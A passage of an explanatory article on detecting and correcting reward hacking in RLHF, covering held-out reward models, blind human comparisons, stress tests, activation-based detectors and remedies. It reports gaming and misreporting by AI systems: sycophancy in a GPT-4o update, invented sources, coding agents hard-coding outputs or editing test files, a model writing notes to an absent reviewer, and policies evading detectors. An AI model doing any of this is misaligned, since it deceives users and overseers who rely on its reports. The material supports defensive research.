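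Per-token entropy can also miss repetition across responses, because a policy may vary its wording while giving every user the same advice, as in the therapy replies. A better check is to sample many responses to many prompts and count shared openings, structures and recommendations. Such a count exposed the identical first lines in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

Response length should have its own curve, preferably alongside a comparison of rewards within length bands like the one by Singhal and colleagues. Someone has to read any extra text to judge whether it is useful.

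### Reward models held out of training

A second reward model can reveal errors that the first can't. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with both. Since the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples before comparing the scores.

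With 52-billion-parameter reward models, scores from the training reward model and the held-out one agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores. The penalty coefficient was only 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the reward. The researchers thought it might be entirely unnecessary.

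The gap means the proxy reward overstated the policy's progress, but quality had not necessarily fallen. The experiment limited responses to 32 tokens, which left little room for padding, so it provides little evidence of how soon a length exploit would appear.

The two reward models can begin to disagree at a much smaller KL divergence. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) ran a similar split test with best-of-n sampling. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward models disagreed only at higher n. On SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, they disagreed from about n = 4, where the KL divergence is 0.64 nats.

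Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same way. A simple model shows how much that matters. Write the two scores as

training score = q + c + a

second score = q + c + b

where q is true quality, c is an error that both reward models share, and a and b are errors that each has alone. If the four parts are independent and normally distributed, the optimal policy at coefficient β raises the average of q, c and a by each one's variance divided by β. It leaves b unchanged. With variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for q, c and a, and β = 0.5, the changes are:

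| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Training score | 2.0 |
| Second score | 1.6 |
| True quality | 1.0 |

The training score overstates the improvement by 1.0, but comparing it with the second score reveals only 0.4 of that. If both scores shared the whole error, they would agree, and the training score would still overstate the improvement by 1.0.

When two reward models share errors, the cause is often the labels. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Splitting the data at random puts these preferences in both halves, so reward models trained on separate halves can both learn to reward fake links. Training the second model on the same data with a different random seed gives an even weaker check, because both models then also train on the same individual labelling mistakes.

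Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy keeps improving on the proxy even on held-out data, so comparing proxy scores on training and held-out data can miss the problem.

A larger evaluator helps with errors caused by a reward model's limited capacity. Bai and colleagues scored policies of seven sizes with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger reward models distinguished the policies more clearly. When they trained policies against small reward models, the largest reward model eventually scored those policies poorly. But a larger model fitted to the same comparisons may learn the labellers' mistakes more accurately. New labellers, different instructions or a different kind of evidence would do more to make the evaluator's errors independent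 of the original reward model's.

The second evaluator's accuracy also needs checking for each type of response. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that a reward model ranked summaries correctly 72% of the time when the better one was longer, but only 34% on the contrasting subset, which is below the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator like that would give high scores to a policy that had learned to pad its summaries.

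### Human comparisons and checkable tasks

People can compare responses from a checkpoint and the reference policy in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. Bai and colleagues describe comparing snapshots this way as rigorous but slow and expensive.

The Bradley-Terry model lets a developer convert a gain in proxy reward into a predicted human preference rate and compare it with the observed rate. If the gain is 1.5 on every prompt, people should prefer the new response 82% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, their choices imply a gain of only 0.4. Bai and colleagues found that their later policies had improved significantly, but crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

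Such comparisons need a correction for length. One way is to fit

P(new response preferred) = σ(u + v · extra length)

and report σ(u), the estimated preference between responses of equal length. Suppose that people prefer the new policy 60% of the time, that its responses are always 80 tokens longer, and that each 100 extra tokens adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Length then accounts for 0.40 of the 0.41 in log-odds, and the corrected preference is almost exactly 50%. In practice, estimating v requires pairs whose lengths differ by varying amounts.

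Automated chat benchmarks needed a similar correction. According to Lambert, one 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as its judge, but the result didn't carry over to real use. Such gaming became bad enough that AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, added linear length corrections. The correction can penalise a response too heavily when its extra length carries useful information. It also doesn't address confident errors, which the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments often accepted.

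Tasks with checkable answers avoid some of these problems. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose to release a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning results over ones that maximised chat scores from language-model judges. A drop in scores on checkable tasks shows that training has damaged some ability, although the cause may be forgetting rather than an exploit.

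*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives coding agents contest problems in an environment where they can easily cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. It withholds 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, and flags a solution as a potential hack if the solution passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one, or if the agent edits or deletes a test file. Language-model judges also read the solutions, and people review the flagged cases.

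The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten independent hidden tests. The other 40% of the time, the tests flag it even if the agent made an honest mistake, whereas a judge can look for the hard-coding itself.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check during training on software tasks. A model inspects each solution that passes the tests, and any solution it classifies as a successful hack receives zero reward. Other model judges search groups of attempts for suspicious successes and for nearly identical solutions with different grades, which suggest a faulty grader. But once a judge's verdict affects the reward, the policy can learn to pass that judge's checks too, so a developer needs at least one evaluator whose verdicts never affect the reward.

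Evaluation scores are noisy, so the rule for raising an alarm also matters. *EvalStop* proposes ending a run after k consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. It tests this rule in a simulator with both healthy and reward-hacking runs. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, the chance of k declines in a row is 1/(k + 1)!, or 1 in 24 for k = 3. Fifty evaluations contain 47 places where such a sequence could start, so about two would occur by chance. Requiring a minimum total fall would reduce these false alarms, but a larger evaluation set wouldn't, because the rule depends only on whether each score is lower than the last.

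### Stress tests that separate form from content

Another approach is to change one feature of a response, leave the rest alone and see how the score moves. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, does this with pairs of responses. One default test compares plain prose with the same content in headers and bullet points. Others compare hedged with authoritative wording, or a response with a version three to four times as long. For each pair, the library computes

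δ = r(altered response) − r(neutral response)

and then divides the average δ by its standard deviation to get an effect size. Its documentation asks for at least 30 pairs per feature and a confidence interval. Suppose that headers add 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 30 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. With five pairs, it would include zero.

These tests identify what a policy could exploit. To find out whether it has done so, a developer can edit its responses at each checkpoint in two ways, first removing the formatting while keeping the facts, then keeping the formatting while introducing an error, such as a wrong date. If removing the formatting lowers the score by 0.1 at an early checkpoint and by 0.9 at a later one, while introducing the error lowers it by 0.8 and then by only 0.2, the score has come to depend mainly on formatting.

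Bai and colleagues give an example of a reward model failing on content. They compared two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other gave a fluent account but said a candidate needs at least 250 electors, when the number is 270. Their reward models scored the second much higher. People wrote both responses, and the researchers suggest that this unfamiliar source may be why the reward models erred so badly.

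Someone has to check that the altered responses differ only in the intended way, since removing a numbered list, for example, can also make instructions harder to follow. The tests also cover only the features that somebody thought to alter, so a reward model could pass all of them and still overrate responses that cite invented sources.

### Counting named behaviours across checkpoints

Developers can also list specific behaviours, such as apologising without cause or claiming to have run a test, and count how often each occurs in responses to a fixed set of prompts. The counts can reveal changes too small to notice in the KL curve, because raising a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 2% requires as little as 0.04 nats of KL divergence.

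Detecting rare behaviours requires large samples. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance of containing none. Classifiers can check more responses than people can read, but they make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of responses, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% will appear to occur at a rate of about 1.1%. People therefore need to read a sample of the flagged responses. They also need to judge whether the behaviour is harmful, because successful training changes many behaviours too.

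Counts of this kind are most useful when developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes these notes to training environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to gain a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. The report doesn't give a KL penalty setting.

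Anthropic started building its monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack rewards it detected only late in training. By spring 2026, its developers were producing environments faster than the tools could vet them. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

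The method can miss behaviour that nobody has listed. After Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

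On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it. The company weighed the testers' impression against the favourable measurements and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

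The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports a KL penalty setting, so the episode is evidence about a badly weighted mix of rewards, not about weak regularisation.

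OpenAI's A/B tests also shared errors with the reward. Their measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users tend to approve of agreement, a flattering model will score well on both the tests and the reward. The testers' judgement came from a different source, which is a reason to take it seriously even though it was vague.

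OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to try certain models before release.

### Reading four checkpoints

The figures below are invented. They describe one run with a reward model fitted to half of a set of human preference comparisons. A second reward model was fitted to the other half. At each checkpoint, people compared 400 pairs of responses blind, and reviewers checked 500 responses for made-up sources.

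| | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward gain | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Second reward model's gain | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| KL (nats) | 4 | 18 | 26 | 30 |
| Average length (tokens) | 210 | 230 | 340 | 350 |
| Preferred to the reference policy | 59% | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| Preferred at equal length | 58% | 66% | 55% | 41% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 41% | 42% | 42% | 37% |
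| Responses with invented sources | 1% | 1% | 6% | 19% |

From step 200 to step 400, the KL divergence more than quadruples, but the policy is improving. Both reward models give it higher scores, the win rate predicted from the proxy gain (71%) is close to the observed 68%, and people prefer the new responses even when length is matched. The ratio of proxy gain to √KL rises only from 0.20 to 0.21.

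Step 600 is difficult to interpret because the measures disagree. The second reward model still nearly agrees with the first, and the raw preference has fallen by only 2 points, which is within the sampling error. However, the proxy gain now predicts a win rate of 82%, and the ratio to √KL has risen to 0.29. At equal length, the preference has dropped by 11 points, about three standard errors. Comparing at equal length could be unfair to longer answers that contain more information, but the number of responses with invented sources has also risen from 5 to 30, which is hard to explain as an improvement. Most likely, labellers rewarded citations without checking them, and both reward models learned to do the same.

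By step 800, the second reward model's score has fallen well behind the first's, people prefer the reference policy's responses at equal length, and performance in mathematics has dropped. The divergence has grown by only 4 nats since step 600. A developer who relied on the split test would probably have kept the checkpoint from step 600. That policy still beats the reference policy, so it may not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Still, the checkpoint from step 400 is the better one to keep, and the responses from the next 200 steps are the ones to read first.

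## Detecting it from inside the reward model and the policy

A reward model reduces each response to one number, and an exploit can get the same number as a good answer. In one test from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 500 high-scoring genuine responses had an average proxy reward of 0.91 and 500 high-scoring exploits had 0.89. On the way to that number, the network computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations, and these may still differ between the two groups. The detectors in this section read the activations of either the reward model or the policy. Unlike the stress tests in the previous section, most of them don't need anyone to name a suspicious feature first. (The next section covers another internal warning sign, the size of the training gradient.)

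### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with a narrow passage in the middle. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a short list of numbers s, 128 of them in the best version, and a small second network computes the reward from that list alone. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from that range. Training minimises

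loss = −E[log σ(r(s_w) − r(s_l))] + c · E[KL(p(s|y_w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s|y_l) ‖ N(0, I))]

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises the encoder for every bit of information it passes on, because a list that matches the standard normal distribution N(0, I) contains no information about the text. The encoder should therefore keep only what helps to predict people's choices. This technique is called an information bottleneck.

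Compression hardly changed accuracy on comparisons like the training data (from 73.6% to 73.7% for helpfulness), but raised it from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also made the reward model harder to exploit. In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, policies trained against an ordinary reward model eventually lost gold reward, while those trained against the compressed one kept gaining. With an ordinary reward model and 25% of the labels wrong, raising the KL penalty coefficient to about 0.001 helped, but raising it further reduced the final gold reward.

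The detector relies on a pattern that Miao and colleagues noticed in the compressed lists. The reference policy's responses form a compact cloud, and most responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised lie well outside it. Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's responses into clusters, using an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
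2. Find the distance d from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the reference policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, which gives an index of 500. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 450 + 800 = 1,250. Because the index is a sum, it also doubles if the developer samples twice as many responses, so every check needs the same sample size.

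When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared, and stayed high. Jumps coincided with outliers on all 16 datasets they used as prompts. They propose stopping a run when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. The rule works for sudden exploits, but it never triggers if an exploit spreads at a steady rate, because each change is then about equal to the average.

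The published pseudocode also treats all isolated points as one cluster, because the clustering algorithm gives them a single "noise" label. If these outliers are widely scattered, their centre can fall in the middle of the ordinary responses, which would hide the outliers.

A 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, drops the clustering and tests each response separately. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud relative to the cloud's width in that direction:

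D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's lists. If those lists are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so one can calculate how often an ordinary response would be this far out. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time. The method flags every response beyond that point and reports the flagged share, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

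In runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply when outliers appeared. Stopping a Llama 2 run on this signal gave better responses, by GPT-4's judgement, than training with a KL penalty. Euclidean distance and cosine distance didn't clearly separate the hacked responses.

The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the nominal 1%. To make the reference lists look normally distributed, the researchers first discard those far from the centre. This shrinks the estimated cloud, so more ordinary responses could fall outside it. A developer can measure the true rate by running the test on fresh responses from the reference policy.

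Both versions work only with a compressed reward model, because an ordinary reward model's representations are more scattered and many outliers are harmless. A developer can still train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use the compressed one only for monitoring, as the researchers did in many of their tests. But if both reward models are trained on the same comparisons, they may learn the same mistakes from the labellers.

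Like the KL penalty, outlier tests are weak against exploits that the reference policy already produces often. If flattery goes from 30% of responses to 96%, each flattering response can still fall within the reference policy's normal range, so the share of responses flagged as outliers need not change. The tests could also flag an excellent answer of a kind that the reference policy never gave.

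### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. In their 2025 study of energy loss, Miao and colleagues define the energy of a list as the sum of its absolute values. The energy loss of a layer is then

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 2), their energies are 6 and 4, so the loss is 2. For a whole response, the researchers average the final layer's loss over all tokens.

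Energy loss rose gradually in training runs with Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and it rose more in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked than in the rest. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2 and on three further datasets, including the Reddit summaries. Since energy loss also rises in ordinary responses, a rise alone does not indicate hacking. Their definition specifies an "excessive" increase but gives no threshold, so a developer would have to set one for each model.

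The researchers explain this through the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. It is zero for a policy that gives the same answer to every prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the maximum possible mutual information. A policy with a very high energy loss would therefore have to ignore part of the prompt, as policies do when they fall back on stock phrases, needless refusals or padding.

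The theorem gives only an upper bound on relevance, so a response with low energy loss can still be irrelevant. Exploits can also be relevant. Flattery depends closely on what the user has said, and a persuasive wrong answer has to address the question, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either to increase the energy loss.

### An auditor trained against an adversary

*Adversarial Reward Auditing* trains a detector, the Auditor, together with a policy, the Hacker, that produces exploits for it to detect. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. The Auditor is a small neural network that uses the reward model's last hidden layer to estimate the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for responses that the Auditor rates as genuine, so it keeps producing new exploits for the Auditor to train on. A store of older exploits keeps the Auditor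 from forgetting them.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so the researchers need a way to select likely exploits. For each prompt, they take the human-preferred response y_w, the rejected one y_l and the Hacker's response y_h, and calculate

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. It is zero if the Hacker scores lower than the preferred response. C is the cosine of the angle, in the hidden layer, between the direction from the rejected response y_l to the preferred response y_w and the direction from y_l to the Hacker's response y_h. If the preferred, rejected and Hacker responses score 2, 1 and 4, G is 2. With C = 0.9, the Hacker improved on the rejected response in much the same way as the preferred response did, and S is only 0.2. With C = 0.2,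 S is 1.6, so the Hacker's response probably becomes a training example of an exploit.

The method's reported average AUC was 0.82 across flattery, excessive length and cheating on programming tests. AUC here is the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, and guessing would give 0.5. Selecting exploits by G alone gave 0.78, and selecting them at random gave 0.58. The full method still reached 0.79 on test responses chosen so that the direction C was misleading.

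On the high-scoring responses described at the start of this section, the Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor's reported false-alarm rates were between 4.4% and 6.8%, and it missed between 5.2% and 8.6% of exploits. Error rates this low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so they must come from different test data than the AUC of 0.82, which is the safer guide to the Auditor's performance.

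The Auditor could partly be learning to tell who wrote a response, because the genuine examples are preferred responses from the original dataset and the Hacker wrote the exploits. During a real run the policy writes every response, so this skill would be useless or would cause false alarms. A fairer test would use good and bad responses from the same policy.

Even with the lower error rates, most of the Auditor's alarms are false when exploits are rare. For flattery, it flags 6.8% of good responses and misses 8.6% of exploits. If 1% of 10,000 responses are exploits, it flags 91 of them along with 673 good responses, so only 12% of its alarms are correct. If a quarter of the responses are exploits, 82% of the alarms are correct. A sustained rise in the flagged share is therefore more informative than any single alarm, as with the named behaviours in the previous section.

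### Reading the policy's activations as it writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, monitor the policy token by token. They train a sparse autoencoder and a linear classifier for each monitored layer. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than the raw values. The classifier converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability. They average the probabilities over tokens and layers and flag a response if the result is at least 0.5.

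They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on written examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They trained the monitor only on the versions fine-tuned on one type of data. The table compares the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks found. A perfect score is 1.

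| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor therefore also worked on mixtures it had not been trained on, although the exploits came from the same dataset throughout. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal was strongest early on in Llama and near the end in Qwen, so a monitor that read only the first few tokens would suit Llama but not Qwen.

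The classifier's training labels depended only on which version of the model had produced each token, so even a harmless sentence from the hacking version counted as hacking. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the fine-tuning data in general. Only the comparison with GPT-4o tests whether it recognises hacking in individual responses.

A larger gap for the study of weak regularisation is that Wilhelm and colleagues taught their models to hack by imitation, with no reward model, reinforcement learning or KL penalty. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether a policy that discovers an exploit during RLHF would show the same activations.

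### Access, cost and the quality of the labels

| Detector | What it reads | Extra work | Reported accuracy | Test on unfamiliar exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (CSI and Mahalanobis) | A compressed reward model | Train that model and run it on samples at each check | Plots, without error rates | Many datasets, but three named kinds of exploit |
| Energy loss | The policy's final layer | Almost none | Plots, without error rates | The same three kinds |
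| Auditor | A frozen reward model's last hidden layer | Train a Hacker and an Auditor | AUC 0.82 | AUC 0.55 to 0.77 on a different kind |
| Activation monitor | Several layers of the policy | Train an autoencoder and a classifier per layer | F1 0.76 to 0.96 | New mixtures of familiar exploits |

All four methods need access to a network's activations, so developers can't use them on someone else's model through an interface that returns only text or scores. Energy loss requires the least extra computation because the policy already computes the necessary values. The Mahalanobis distance also requires little computation once the compressed reward model exists, at roughly 16,000 multiplications per response for a list of 128 numbers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier index lags behind the training run and requires fresh responses to test prompts. The Auditor requires the most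 computation because it needs an additional reinforcement learning run before the main one.

The choice of network the detector reads also matters. A frozen reward model gives the same activations for the same text throughout a run, but the policy's activations change with every update. An autoencoder or threshold fitted to them at the start may therefore be out of date later, even if the policy hasn't learned any exploit.

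Only the Auditor's developers directly tested their detector on a kind of exploit it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on flattery or on length detected the other nearly as well as the one it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests gave an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than chance. The outlier and energy-loss detectors need no examples of exploits, so in principle they could find new ones. But GPT-4 labelled their test responses using instructions that listed only severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, so the tests would not have counted finding any other kind of exploit as a success.

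Three of the four detectors were checked mainly against another language model's labels. The Auditor's tests relied more on task measures, such as whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, though GPT-4 decided which programs counted as cheating. The 2025 follow-up to *InfoRM* reports that GPT-4's labels agree closely with human evaluation. But Wen and colleagues found that people in a hurry accept many persuasive errors, so labels that match human judgment could still be wrong.

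Labelling errors can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose 10% of responses are exploits, and the labelling model misses a fifth of them and wrongly labels 5% of the good responses as exploits. Against those labels, a perfect detector would get an F1 score of only 0.71, while a detector that copied all the labelling model's mistakes would get 1. High agreement with GPT-4 is good evidence that a detector can replace GPT-4 for routine checks at lower cost. To find out whether the detector catches exploits that GPT-4 misses, researchers need the slow expert review or checkable tasks described earlier.

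### When training uses the detector

Once a developer has a detector, it is tempting to put it in the reward. The 2025 follow-up to *InfoRM* subtracts a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The energy-loss study subtracts a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reference policy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* multiplies the reward by a power of the Auditor's probability. (This last method needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.)

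The results so far are encouraging. In helpfulness comparisons judged by GPT-4, a Llama 3 policy trained with the energy-loss penalty won 59% and lost 11% against one trained with a KL penalty. With the Auditor, a Llama 3.1 policy gave in to users' wrong suggestions 36% of the time, compared with 54% with a KL penalty and 68% with neither. It cheated on 18% of programming problems, down from 57%, although the reference policy cheated on only 4%.

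But the combined score is a new proxy reward, and the detector's mistakes are now part of it. The three-response example shows what can follow. Suppose that a detector recognises 90% of the exploits that the reference policy produces and never raises a false alarm. In one case, the developer only watches it. In the other, training deducts 3 points whenever it recognises an exploit, which removes the whole reward for that response. The optimal policies are:

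| β | Exploits, watching only | Share recognised | Exploits, detector in the reward | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 90% | 0.25% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 90% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 96.2% | 90% | 72% | under 0.01% |

Adding the detector to the reward raises true reward from −0.03 to 0.39 at β = 0.5. But it also ruins the detector, because training then favours exploits that the detector doesn't recognise. At the same β, alarms fall from 0.09% to 0.05% of responses while exploits become 25 times as common. The detector loses its value faster when the KL penalty is weaker.

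A real detector may fare better or worse than this. The exploits it misses may be harder for the policy to find, and a developer can retrain the detector on new exploits. The worst case is a detector that reads the policy's activations, because training can then change what the detector measures without improving the response. Wang and colleagues describe a similar process between policies and evaluators in general, in which each adapts to the other and their shared blind spots become stable instead of disappearing.

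*Adversarial Reward Auditing* freezes the Auditor before the final training run, on the grounds that the Hacker has already tested it under greater pressure. The argument is reasonable, but the paper also says that a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers have retrained only once, and the same objection applies to a frozen Auditor.

A policy is much less likely to learn to evade a detector that is used only to decide when to stop training, because no update rewards it for avoiding alarms. However, developers who try many settings and keep the run with the fewest alarms may still select for exploits that the detector misses. The 2025 follow-up chose the strengths of both its compression and its distance penalty partly based on the share of outliers. It also reports that policies trained with the distance penalty have few outliers. Because the penalty acts on the same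 distance that defines an outlier, this result would be expected even if the policies were still hacking, so the separate GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence of whether they had stopped.

A developer who trains on one detector needs a second one that is not part of the reward, as with the judges in the previous section. People can also read a random sample of the responses that neither detector flagged. In the example at β = 0.5, 300 unflagged responses would contain about seven exploits.

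## Correcting a run, and training without a reference penalty

A developer who catches a policy inventing sources has to decide what to change. If they return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with the same reward model and β, the policy will probably start inventing sources again a few hundred steps later. When Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, it also changed the environments where the model had learned the behaviour.

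### Reducing the distance

A larger β shrinks the factor exp(r/β) by which training multiplies the probability of an overrated response. A KL cap limits how far the policy can move, and returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes some of that movement. None of these measures corrects the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so the best a developer can expect from any of these measures is the peak of the existing curve of true reward against KL divergence. That peak may be low if the reward model favours a common exploit such as flattery.

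Raising β mid-run can also be slower than returning to an earlier checkpoint. At β = 0.25 in the three-response example, the policy gives the exploit 96% of the time. Suppose the developer raises β to 1 and continues with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and putting the penalty in the reward. About 73% of the groups will contain only the exploit. Every response in such a group gets the same penalised score, so the group doesn't change the policy. An earlier checkpoint still produces the alternatives often enough to compare them.

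### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Another approach is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole pipeline four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. They trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. With β at 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 nats from the reference policy reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, so nearly all the protection against reward hacking had to come from the reward model.

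In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there. This happened even when each reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons, and so on no more data than the first. The improvement must therefore have come from training on the kind of text the policy was now writing. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

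Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, because once a policy produces only a few different responses, training with a better reward model has few alternatives to reinforce. When they started from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters, results improved with each round, but the most badly overoptimised runs could not recover.

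This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' estimate that k refits would move the peak k times further out, which assumes that the policy continues from where it was. But each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds ran well past the peak. Their result is a reason not to continue from a damaged policy, and it doesn't show whether refitting more often, before any damage, would work as estimated. The reward models were also tiny and short of data, so extra comparisons may have helped more than they would in a large project.

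Unlike a gold model, people don't label consistently. If labellers reward citations without checking them, fresh comparisons will add many more examples of the same mistake. To fix that kind of error, the developer has to change the labellers, their instructions or the time they have.

### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

An older remedy needs no new labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores conservatively, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. In the three-response example, suppose the original reward model scores the exploit at 3, four others score it at −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, and all five agree on the other responses. Averaging the scores gives 0.7, which at β = 0.5 cuts the exploit from 20% of responses to 0.25%. Taking the minimum,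 −1, makes the exploit rarer than it was under the reference policy.

If all five models score the exploit at 3, the ensemble does too. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a shared error in their reward models, which all overrated formulaic answers. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and did no better than with the latest one alone, although combining larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, worked nearly as well as pooling the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that ensembles also lower the scores of familiar responses that the reward model rates accurately.

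Pessimistic training looks for overrated responses and lowers their scores before the policy can exploit them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

[average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses] + w · (prediction loss on the comparisons)

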